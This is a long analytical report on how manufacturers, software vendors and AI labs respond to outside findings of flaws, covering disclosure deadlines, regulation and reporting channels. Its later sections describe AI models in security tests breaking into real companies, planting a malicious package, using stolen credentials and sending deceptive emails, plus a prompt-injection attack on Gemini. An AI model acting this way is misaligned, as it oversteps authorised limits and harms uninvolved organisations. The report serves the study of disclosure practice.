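Remote delivery only helped remedies reach more cars. Waymo updated every car with a remedy that did not work, while Fiat Chrysler reached 99% of its cars with the help of USB sticks. Reporting channels have a similar limit. They get a report read, but the company still needs a reason to accept it. Boeing and AECL both answered quickly and still denied the hazard.

The effect of legal protection is almost impossible to test here because hardly any of the finders had it. Protection probably matters most earlier, when researchers decide what to study, and these cases leave out flaws that nobody looked for.

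All three cases that passed every test had outside checking. This is partly circular, because the third test requires outsiders to examine the remedy. But the checks also changed the remedies. California and the EPA rejected Volkswagen's first plans, and hospitals and regulators got the manufacturer of the Therac-25 to add hardware protections. Checking achieved less when the checkers could not refuse a remedy. Insurers measured the poor uptake of the Hyundai and Kia software, but the software remained a partial remedy. The most useful combination seems to be an outsider who can test the repair and an authority that can make the manufacturer improve it.

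### What 16 cases can show

One counterexample can show that a condition is not sufficient, or not necessary, for a genuine fix, so the table can rule out simple claims such as "publicity always works". It cannot show how much any condition raises the chance of success. Seven yes-or-no conditions allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and 16 cases can cover at most an eighth of them.

The conditions also tend to occur together. A deadly accident brings proof, publicity and a regulator at once, so nobody can tell from these cases which of them led the company to act. Regulators also choose where to intervene, and they may use their strongest powers on the most obvious hazards, which manufacturers would have found hardest to ignore anyway. Famous cases like these also overrepresent conflict.

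### Does disclosure make software companies patch faster?

Ordinary software offers much larger samples. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. The released data cover 2001 to 2003, according to Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-analysed them.

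The study used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a patch appears on a given day if none has appeared before. Disclosure raised that chance to nearly two and a half times its previous level. To see what this means, suppose the chance is a steady 1% a day while a flaw is secret and 2.5% once it is public:

- Secret: 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50, so half the flaws have a patch after about 69 days.
- Public: 0.975²⁸ ≈ 0.49, so half have one after about 28 days.

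The real chance varies over time and between vendors, but the example shows that the effect is large. It may not be entirely causal, because finders choose which flaws to publish. They might go public sooner with flaws that are easy to fix, which would exaggerate the effect, or with flaws that a stubborn vendor has ignored, which would understate it.

### Project Zero's record with deadlines

For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when flaws were made public. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. In 2014 the team began setting a 90-day disclosure deadline.

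By February 2015 vendors had fixed 154 of its bugs, 85% of them within 90 days (Google (2015) gave the figures when it extended the deadline to the rest of the company). Over the next ten years, with 14 extra days available for a patch that was nearly ready, the record up to July 2025 was:

- Reports counted: 1,927
- Fixed within 90 days: 1,629, or 84.5%
- Fixed in the 14 extra days: 238, or 12.4%
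- Published without a patch: 60, or 3.1%

The share of flaws fixed within 90 days barely changed, but the average time vendors took to fix them fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021 (Schoen, 2022). One vendor responded to the policy by releasing security updates twice as often, which would also have helped with flaws that other people reported.

This is good evidence that deadlines work, though it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. The whole industry was learning to handle reports during those years, and Project Zero kept changing which products it studied. Schoen warned that vendors may handle the team's reports faster than others because they trust them and know that publication will follow. Some vendors have put Project Zero's reports ahead of those without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from slower handling of other people's reports.

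The newest fix times suggest that the shorter deadlines will be hard to meet. The November 3 update of Project Zero's *reporting transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, gave fix times for 57 flaws reported in 2026. The median was 42 days. Only three fixes took more than 90 days, but 21 took more than 60 (the limit from February 2027) and 38 took more than 30 (the limit from January 2028).

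Six more flaws were overdue and still unfixed. Five were in Android or Google's own Pixel phones, and the oldest had been open for more than seven months. Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025* includes three flaws in BigWave, a video component of Pixel phones, that took about 200 days to fix. Google created the best-known deadline in the industry and still misses it, so the threat of publication is not enough to ensure timely fixes. Some flaws would also take any company a long time to fix. Project Zero has extended its deadline in ten cases, including 216 days for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

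### What happens after publication

Software flaws can remain unfixed long after they become public. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% of the security issues had no patch 30 days after disclosure. It also cites a study of 1,396 reports about packages for the programming language Python, in which developers fixed 41% only after the flaw was public, with a median delay of two months. Many of these projects have no paid staff and no regulator, so embarrassment may be the only pressure on them to fix flaws.

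Who reports a flaw may matter more than how severe it is. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Handling Times in CPython* (2024) found that flaws in CPython, the standard version of Python, took a median of 267 days to fix. Who reported the flaw explained differences in speed, but severity did not. Well-known reporters may write better reports or get more attention. Arora and colleagues had found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, so the effect of severity may differ between companies and volunteer projects.

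Patches also have to reach users. Schoen could measure writing and releasing a patch separately for three open-source web browsers, where developers took an average of 8.8 days to write a public patch and another 37.3 days to release it to users. The gap can be longer when one company's component sits inside another's product. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, pointed out that a flaw is fixed for users only when users install the patch, not when a chip maker sends it to a phone maker. For 46 of the 57 flaws in its 2026 list, Project Zero does not know when the first user's device was protected.

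Speed can also lower quality. In August 2022 the Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty that covers many companies' products, changed its deadlines because too many patches were incomplete or ineffective, as Hurley (2022) reported. Project Zero has seen first patches that missed part of the problem or introduced a new one. Its researchers offer to check patches before release.

AI now produces many more findings, and vendors may not be able to keep up. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large American organisations that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws, with Chinese technology firms that could not use it. The group with access more than doubled its vulnerability disclosures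 and took no longer to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the group's vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points afterwards.

This suggests that receiving many findings does not necessarily slow repairs at companies with large security teams. It is weaker evidence about small makers of insulin pumps, which also work under different disclosure rules. Mosk could not see whether users installed the patches.

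Better statistics would require better records. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a framework that defines nine dates in the life of a vulnerability, including when the vendor learned of it and when users installed the fix. Its designers observed that vendors and coordinators seldom publish these dates. Unless we know when a vendor learned of a flaw, we cannot calculate how long it went without acting on the report. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical flaws, found that the average time between reserving a flaw's catalogue number and publishing it had fallen to about 33 days in 2024, but that faster disclosure did not necessarily bring faster repair.

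### How the law supplied missing conditions

The law behind American car recalls followed an outside finding. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of selling dangerously designed cars. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September.

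The Act required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects and let the government order them to do so. In 1974, Congress added a requirement that manufacturers repair the defects for free. The Act also lets anyone petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, and the agency must answer within 120 days.

Rules on medical devices started as advice. In December 2016, less than two weeks before it confirmed the flaws in St. Jude's devices, the FDA issued guidance on cybersecurity for products already on sale. It recommended that manufacturers adopt a policy for coordinated disclosure. It also offered them a bargain for serious vulnerabilities. The agency would not enforce its usual reporting requirement for corrections if:

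1. nobody was known to have died or suffered serious harm;
2. the company told customers about the risk, with interim protections, within 30 days;
3. it distributed a fix within 60 days;
4. it belonged to a group that shares information about vulnerabilities.

The bargain rewarded speed and openness, but companies could ignore it. Medtronic's slow response over its programmers began the following year.

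Congress made some of this binding in December 2022. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers applications for new internet-capable devices submitted from March 29, 2023. The manufacturer must include a plan for handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure, and a list of the device's software components. It must also be able to supply patches, and must supply them as soon as possible for critical flaws. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks these things, so a reporting channel and a means of repair are now conditions of sale. But the law does not cover older devices unless the maker changes them enough to need a new review, so it would not have helped people who wore pumps that nobody could update.

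European authorities can refuse to approve a design like the Jeep's before anyone buys the car, whereas NHTSA usually acts only after the sale. UN Regulation 155, adopted in June 2020, requires a carmaker to show an approval authority that it can manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years, and the carmaker must report on its monitoring of attacks at least once a year. The EU has applied the rule to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

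The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products with software. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must:

- send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours;
- send a fuller notice within 72 hours;
- send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protection becomes available;
- inform affected users.

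From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to maintain a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a fix. This should make it unlawful in most cases to patch a security flaw without disclosing it, though a company may delay publication if the risks justify it.

The Act requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of a flaw reported by a researcher only if somebody is already exploiting it, so GM would not have had to tell them about the OnStar flaw. The Act also exempts cars, medical devices and aircraft that other EU safety laws cover, and those laws do not all impose the same deadlines.

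### How regulation fails

A regulator with strong powers can be too slow to use them. A 2023 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, found that 33 of the 35 NHTSA defect investigations it sampled had missed the agency's own time limits.

| Type of investigation | Target in days | Average, 2018–2019 sample | Average, 2021 sample |
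|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis, the more detailed stage | 365 | 1,001 | 307 |
| Decision on a public petition | 120 | 339 | 175 |
| Check on a recall's remedy | 120 | 488 | None sampled |

The true averages are probably longer, because 15 of the 35 investigations were still open when the auditors counted. The later sample looks better partly because its cases had less time to run. One petitioner waited 695 days for a refusal. Staff blamed the delays on a surge of correspondence, slow replies from manufacturers, a wish to keep good working relationships with them, and the time it took to phrase refusals tactfully.

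More staff did not solve the problem. The defects office grew from 54 employees to 88 between 2016 and 2021 but opened about as many investigations each year as before. The number of investigations understates NHTSA's influence, because manufacturers often agreed to a recall after discussions, without an investigation. In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 88 investigations. But the auditors also found that 41% of the records of possible defects had no priority score, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks.

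These weaknesses are long-standing, as testimony by the Office of Inspector General lists audits of NHTSA's defects office in 2002 and 2004. A later audit, after GM's ignition-switch recalls, found poor data analysis, training and use of the agency's authority, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015). Manufacturers can also withhold information from a regulator. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for deliberately concealing defects from NHTSA.

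The FAA requires approval before sale, but it delegates much of the certification work to manufacturers' own engineers. They know the design better than a government inspector could, and the agency would need many more specialists to replace them. The 737 MAX's broken sensor alert showed the risk of delegating this work.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf, bans companies from interfering with their work, and makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The Act kept delegation, so approval before sale still depends on what the manufacturer's employees notice and are willing to report.

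Device approval has a similar weakness. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle Department of Justice allegations about machines it sold to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The department alleged that Illumina had falsely claimed that its software met cybersecurity standards, and that it had no adequate programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The FDA had warned laboratories about flaws in the company's software in 2022 and 2023, but the case began when a former Illumina manager sued under a law against defrauding the government. The manager received $1.9 million of the settlement. The law applied only because the government was a customer. Illumina paid about 0.2% of one year's revenue, so a company might reasonably conclude that settling such a case would cost less than running a proper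 security programme.

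## How do AI labs respond to outside findings now?

When academics took control of a GM car in 2010, the company had no formal channel for their report. The largest AI developers have such channels and generally welcome reports of conventional security holes. They are much less willing to accept reports that a model makes things up, produces harmful content or can be talked out of its safety rules. In the best-documented cases of 2026, the companies corrected faulty test systems quickly, but the public learned of the problem six days to seven weeks after the companies did.

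### What AI companies say they accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched the vendors' websites, the main bug bounty platforms and a directory of security contacts for any way to report a flaw.

Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36% of those they examined. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. Just 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that build their own models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a channel.

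Policies that mention AI flaws treat them very differently depending on the type:

| Type of flaw | Times included | Times excluded | Share included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction: copying a model by studying its answers | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning: planting harmful examples in training data | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection: slipping instructions into text that a model reads | 10 | 4 | 71% |
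| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking: getting a model to ignore its safety rules | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination: false statements that a model presents as fact | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These shares cover only the policies that mention each flaw, and most vendors take no position. Just 5% of all 264 vendors accept reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Such problems made up 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their sample. The incident records come largely from news coverage, so they probably overcount problems that journalists are likely to notice, such as an abusive chatbot, relative to less visible ones, such as a stolen model.

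The companies gave several reasons for excluding flaws. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. Meta excluded results that nobody can reproduce consistently. OpenAI said that flaws in a model's behaviour are not separate faults that it can fix directly, and that solving them usually takes substantial research.

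These are reasonable grounds for not paying a bounty, since a company must be able to confirm what it pays for, but weaker grounds for not wanting the report. Medtronic could not repair its old insulin pumps either, but reports about them eventually led to warnings and replacements.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive (46 vendors, 17%): the company explains how to report AI flaws, even if it excludes some of them.
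- Silent (115 vendors, 44%): the company has a channel, but its own policy does not address AI flaws.
- Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%): the company refuses AI reports or has no channel.

The "restrictive" label is a little harsh, because only seven of those vendors refused AI reports outright. The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 96. A vendor may also fix AI flaws without mentioning AI in its policy, as the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, did when it patched a serious prompt injection flaw.

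### The largest labs' policies

In records running to August 2025, Piao and colleagues counted Google, Meta and Anthropic among nine "active supporters", companies that encouraged reports about AI and explained in some detail what they would accept. Anthropic asked for reports about safety problems in its model Claude and had expanded its bounty to cover weaknesses in Claude's safeguards. Meta listed factors that would reduce a reward, such as an attack giving only limited internal access.

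OpenAI paid for reports of security flaws through a bug bounty, but it directed complaints about a model's behaviour to a separate channel that paid nothing. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's AI bounty defined four kinds of prompt attack and accepted reports of three, while complaints about content had to go elsewhere.

In at least one respect, researchers who report AI flaws are better placed than the people who reported flaws in the Jeep or the Megamos chip without any legal protection. A safe-harbour clause appears in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that don't mention it. Piao and colleagues also found 33 bounty programmes with public information about rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

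The policies have tended to lag behind the research. Academics published the first attack for copying a model in 2016, but no vendor in the study clearly said it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors responded faster to prompt injection, perhaps because it resembles attacks that security teams already knew. Asana, which makes work-management software, accepted reports of it as early as 2020.

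### A shared reporting form

One flaw may affect several companies' models, so a researcher who finds it may have to report it several times. Longpre and colleagues, who developed FLARE-AI, compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

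Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The reporting forms also often left out details that developers need. Most asked only for the model's name, although a model may behave differently depending on its version and on whether someone uses it through a website or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

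Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about a shared form. The resulting system guides the reporter through eight steps, which amount to the following:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
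2. The form asks further questions that fit those answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a detailed report can fill up to 30.
3. The reporter downloads the finished report or chooses which developers, agencies and databases should receive it.
4. The system sends each of them a copy in a standard format that their own software can process.

If the report involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and ends there, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

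The FLARE-AI reporting form could spare researchers a lot of repeated work, and it makes a competitor with the same flaw more likely to hear about it. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, and the designers then clarified some confusing terms and added some missing options. These trials tested the form itself, and it is still unknown whether using it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Developers who receive a report this way have no greater duty to act on it than before.

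### Four labs and one faulty test

In 2026 four of the largest labs had to respond to essentially the same problem. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models for their developers, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but some of the test machines were online by mistake, and a fictional company had the same name as a real one.

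The problem came to light because of a different incident. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped another test through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the flaw privately to the software's maker and worked with Hugging Face on the investigation.

Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which began on July 23. By the next day the company had found three incidents:

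- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company whose name matched the fictional one. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
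- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

The other labs' cases emerged separately. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the same week that its model had been involved in a breach during a test run by the firm Irregular. Google's case emerged in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May,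 once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository.

The last column of the table uses the same six responses as for manufacturers.

| Company | Learned of the breaches | Told the public | Main explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 23 to 24, from its own review | July 30 | A misunderstanding with Irregular left test machines online | Public patch |
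| OpenAI | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 | A misconfigured test, in which the model took a real site for part of the exercise | Public patch |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | First week of August | A misconfigured test | Public patch |
| Google | Late July, according to Irregular | September 18 | Gemini stopped once it recognised real companies, and did no damage | Quiet patch, then public confirmation |

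The comparison with manufacturers is loose because the first thing to correct was Irregular's test system, not a product that customers were using. Nobody sued a finder, and EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said the firm had corrected the setup error the same day.

Irregular and Anthropic give different accounts of who told whom. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Anthropic says it found its own incidents and told Irregular about them on July 27, two days before Irregular contacted OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, in which case Anthropic's review may have led Irregular to check its other clients' tests.

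凤凰网科技's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, instead says that Irregular informed Google in May. That would more than double how long Google stayed silent. The July date is more likely, since Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before Anthropic's review.

### Why did Google wait?

Google did not confirm that its Gemini model had hacked three companies until the Wall Street Journal contacted it. It had told the companies but thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Two of Google's reasons were that the incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what people intended, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies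 in security test* (2026).

Google also compared Gemini to an ethical hacker who helps companies through a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because a hacker in a bug bounty has the company's permission to test certain systems, and these three companies had given none. Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real, which was better than what Claude Opus 4.7 did.

This case shows how others can benefit when a lab publishes a minor fault, though keeping quiet can be reasonable once the people affected have been told. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to find three break-ins that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had noticed. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, told the Wall Street Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and reveals no wider pattern.

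Irregular was not forthcoming either. On August 7 it declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients, although it later said it had already notified Google by then.

### A supplier's mistake or the models' behaviour?

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the episode was mainly about managing a supplier, because a single faulty test environment caused breaches that had looked like four labs separately losing control of their models. Irregular similarly called the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

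The faulty setup explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they behaved so differently once there. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar on the systems showed 2026. To create the account it needed, it looked for an email address, then a phone number, then money to pay for the phone number. Repairing Irregular's network would prevent a repeat of this incident but would not change how the model reasons.

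Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it accepted that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that were not ideal. It changed its emphasis in September, when it judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models' behaviour was misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Google had reached the opposite conclusion about Gemini, but both judgements may be right, since Gemini stopped.

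In the labs' defence, these tests measured what a model can do without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks. But the companies that the models broke into had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic also promised changes beyond Irregular's network: closer monitoring of test records, stricter checks on the firms it hires, and more training on the behaviour Mythos 5 had shown. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a review could provide the kind of outside check that accompanied the best repairs to cars and medical devices. According to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), labs and security firms were also reconsidering how they run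 cyber tests.

### Findings by and about governments

Irregular worked for the labs, so its reports are not clearly inside or outside findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is more clearly an outsider. AISI was running its own test of models from two labs and had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools. On July 28 its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

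AISI identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the exercise. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used an access token that another lab's model had left in public view, and it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but that setup did not work. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 went much further, inventing online identities, planting malicious code in a real software project and sending deceptive emails to the project's developers.

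AISI told OpenAI on August 3, and both published accounts the next day. OpenAI described what its model had done and promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access and incident reporting. It also pointed out that AISI had not told the models how they could use the open internet, an omission AISI itself had named as a possible cause. OpenAI responded promptly and publicly, but it could hardly have stayed silent because AISI was publishing anyway. The approaching conference talk had put Fiat Chrysler in a similar position.

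Australia's government waited much longer to hear that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

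The three months are counted from the breach, so OpenAI's own delay was shorter if it discovered the breach later. If OpenAI corrected the fault before it told the government, its response was a quiet patch, with less excuse than Google had in the Irregular case. Google at least told the companies whose systems Gemini had entered, whereas OpenAI kept the organisation responsible for the system waiting. An organisation that does not know about a break-in cannot check what the intruder saw or change its passwords.

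### METR and Anthropic's risk report

An outsider may also find fault with what a lab says about its models. On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it had understated this acceleration.

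Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Boeing also kept its evidence private in the dispute over the 787, and did not show its test results even to the researcher who had reported the flaws. METR, by contrast, saw Anthropic's data, which makes its conclusion more credible than an ordinary outsider's estimate, but other researchers cannot check that conclusion.

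Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The statement came five days after METR's assessment, but this does not show that METR prompted it. A company about to sell shares has its own reasons to update what it tells investors. The statement also had a different basis from METR's finding, which concerned a speed-up that had already happened. Of the responses on the list, the statement is closest to a public patch, though the company changed its account of its risks, not a product.

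Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Over several weeks, it shared its methods and results with outside assessors and asked for their recommendations. This kind of invited review can find mistakes before any user is exposed to them. But the lab chooses the reviewers and decides what they see, so invited review cannot replace reports from people the lab did not choose.

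### Security flaws around the models

Labs and their suppliers seem most comfortable with flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three that the security firm found in Google's Gemini assistant. An attacker could obtain a user's private data by planting instructions in server logs or search results, which Gemini would later read and follow. Google patched the flaws, according to both Tenable and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*.

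This followed the usual order of coordinated disclosure and ended in a public patch. Google had a clear fault to correct, and the finder was going to publish. A report that Gemini flatters its users would have no stolen file as proof and no obvious test of whether a fix had worked.

A flaw is harder to report to the right company when it lies in software that connects a model to something else. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI assistants to use other programs, in November 2024 and handed it to an independent foundation in December 2025. Many companies have built their own software around it.

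In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in such software. The researchers first searched by hand, then used an AI testing tool to speed up the search. One of them, Yuval Elbar, said the work took three days from then on.

Developers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but had not yet fixed many of those it reported privately. The fixes may have come before publication, since researchers often wait for a fix before publishing, so this difference does not show that publicity brought the fixes. Readers also cannot judge how serious the unpublished flaws are, and a security firm has a commercial interest in making them sound alarming.

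Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the clearest of these cases. The researchers got past some authentication checks in its MCP software and performed unauthorised operations in a test account. On October 27, AWS confirmed the vulnerability in a public bulletin, told users to upgrade and thanked Elbar. The patch was public, but it protects only the users who install it.

Despite the headline, the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, said the flaws came mostly from how developers had used MCP, not from the protocol itself. The academics had similarly found that nearly all the Impala's weaknesses lay where one company's code met another's. A developer who uses someone else's protocol and model can easily assume that one of their makers is checking the connection.

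Piao and colleagues suggest that companies that build products on another firm's model should either forward relevant reports to that firm or tell researchers which models they use. Without this information, a researcher may send a correct report to a company that cannot fix the flaw.

### Deadlines for other companies' software

AI labs also report flaws in other people's software, and they set strict terms when they do. Anthropic has set new deadlines of 30 and 45 days, and it will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available instead of 45. The deadline remains seven days if attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

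In return, Anthropic includes guidance with each report, adds a patch or temporary protection where it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them many findings. But its announcement sets no deadline for Anthropic to fix flaws that outsiders report in Claude.

OpenAI has been less definite about timing. Its proposal for handling critical flaws in widely used software grew out of two months of work on PHP, a programming language behind many websites. According to Zorz, the proposal has five stages, from confirming the bug to helping operators after a patch is released, and maintainers have the final say on who learns about the bug early. OpenAI did not specify how long the disclosure window should be and asked maintainers, researchers and operators for their views.

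AI companies usually promise to respond to researchers who report flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI gave a timeline for responding to reports, about twice the share among policies that don't mention it. A timeline can spare a researcher months of silence like those Rios described after he reported the Hospira pumps, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will fix the flaw.

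A developer may have to retrain a model to change its behaviour, and nobody can be sure in advance that the retraining will work, so there is a fair case for treating models differently. Anthropic already allows extra time for flaws in critical infrastructure for comparable reasons. These difficulties justify a longer deadline for models, or one that requires a public explanation if no repair exists, but they don't justify having no deadline.

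Anthropic argues for shorter deadlines because someone else may soon find the same bug. This reasoning also applies to Claude, since people rediscover jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks end up on social media. A slow response to a private report leaves users exposed whether the flaw is a software bug or a jailbreak.

Google comes closest to accepting the terms it sets for others, because Project Zero holds Google's products to the same deadline as other companies' products. But the overdue Google flaws on Project Zero's list were in phone software. A researcher who reports that Gemini behaves dangerously cannot count on that deadline, especially if the behaviour falls outside Google's bounty rules.

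## How does a flaw in an AI model differ from a defect in a car or a pump?

The software in a car or an insulin pump consists of instructions written by people, so an engineer who finds the faulty one can usually correct it. An AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can yet identify which of them make a model flatter its users. The remedies used for cars and pumps therefore work well for the ordinary software around a model and less well for what the model has learned. A developer can make bad behaviour rarer, but showing that it has gone is much harder.

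### Bugs around the model and flaws inside it

After AWS corrected the authentication checks in its software for connecting models to other programs, anyone could test the fix by repeating the researchers' attack. It is harder to confirm that a model has stopped deceiving its users, because a few honest answers would not prove it.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has built its disclosure rules around this difference. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if others can reproduce it and it meets three conditions:

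- People widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Attackers could use it to do concrete harm in the near term.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer first about most conventional security holes and a few severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak that works on many kinds of harmful request. It generally publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree on more time and the developer is making a real effort to address the flaw. Limits for ordinary software range from Anthropic's 30 or 45 days to the 90 days in Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

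Transluce classifies most other problems with a model's conduct as behavioural flaws, including flattery, manipulation, hate speech and poor handling of mental health. It sets no fixed wait before publishing these, but considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Publishing a car-key attack helps thieves, but reporting that a chatbot encourages delusions does little to help attackers and lets people choose a safer product. Transluce may therefore publish a behavioural flaw without first warning the developer.

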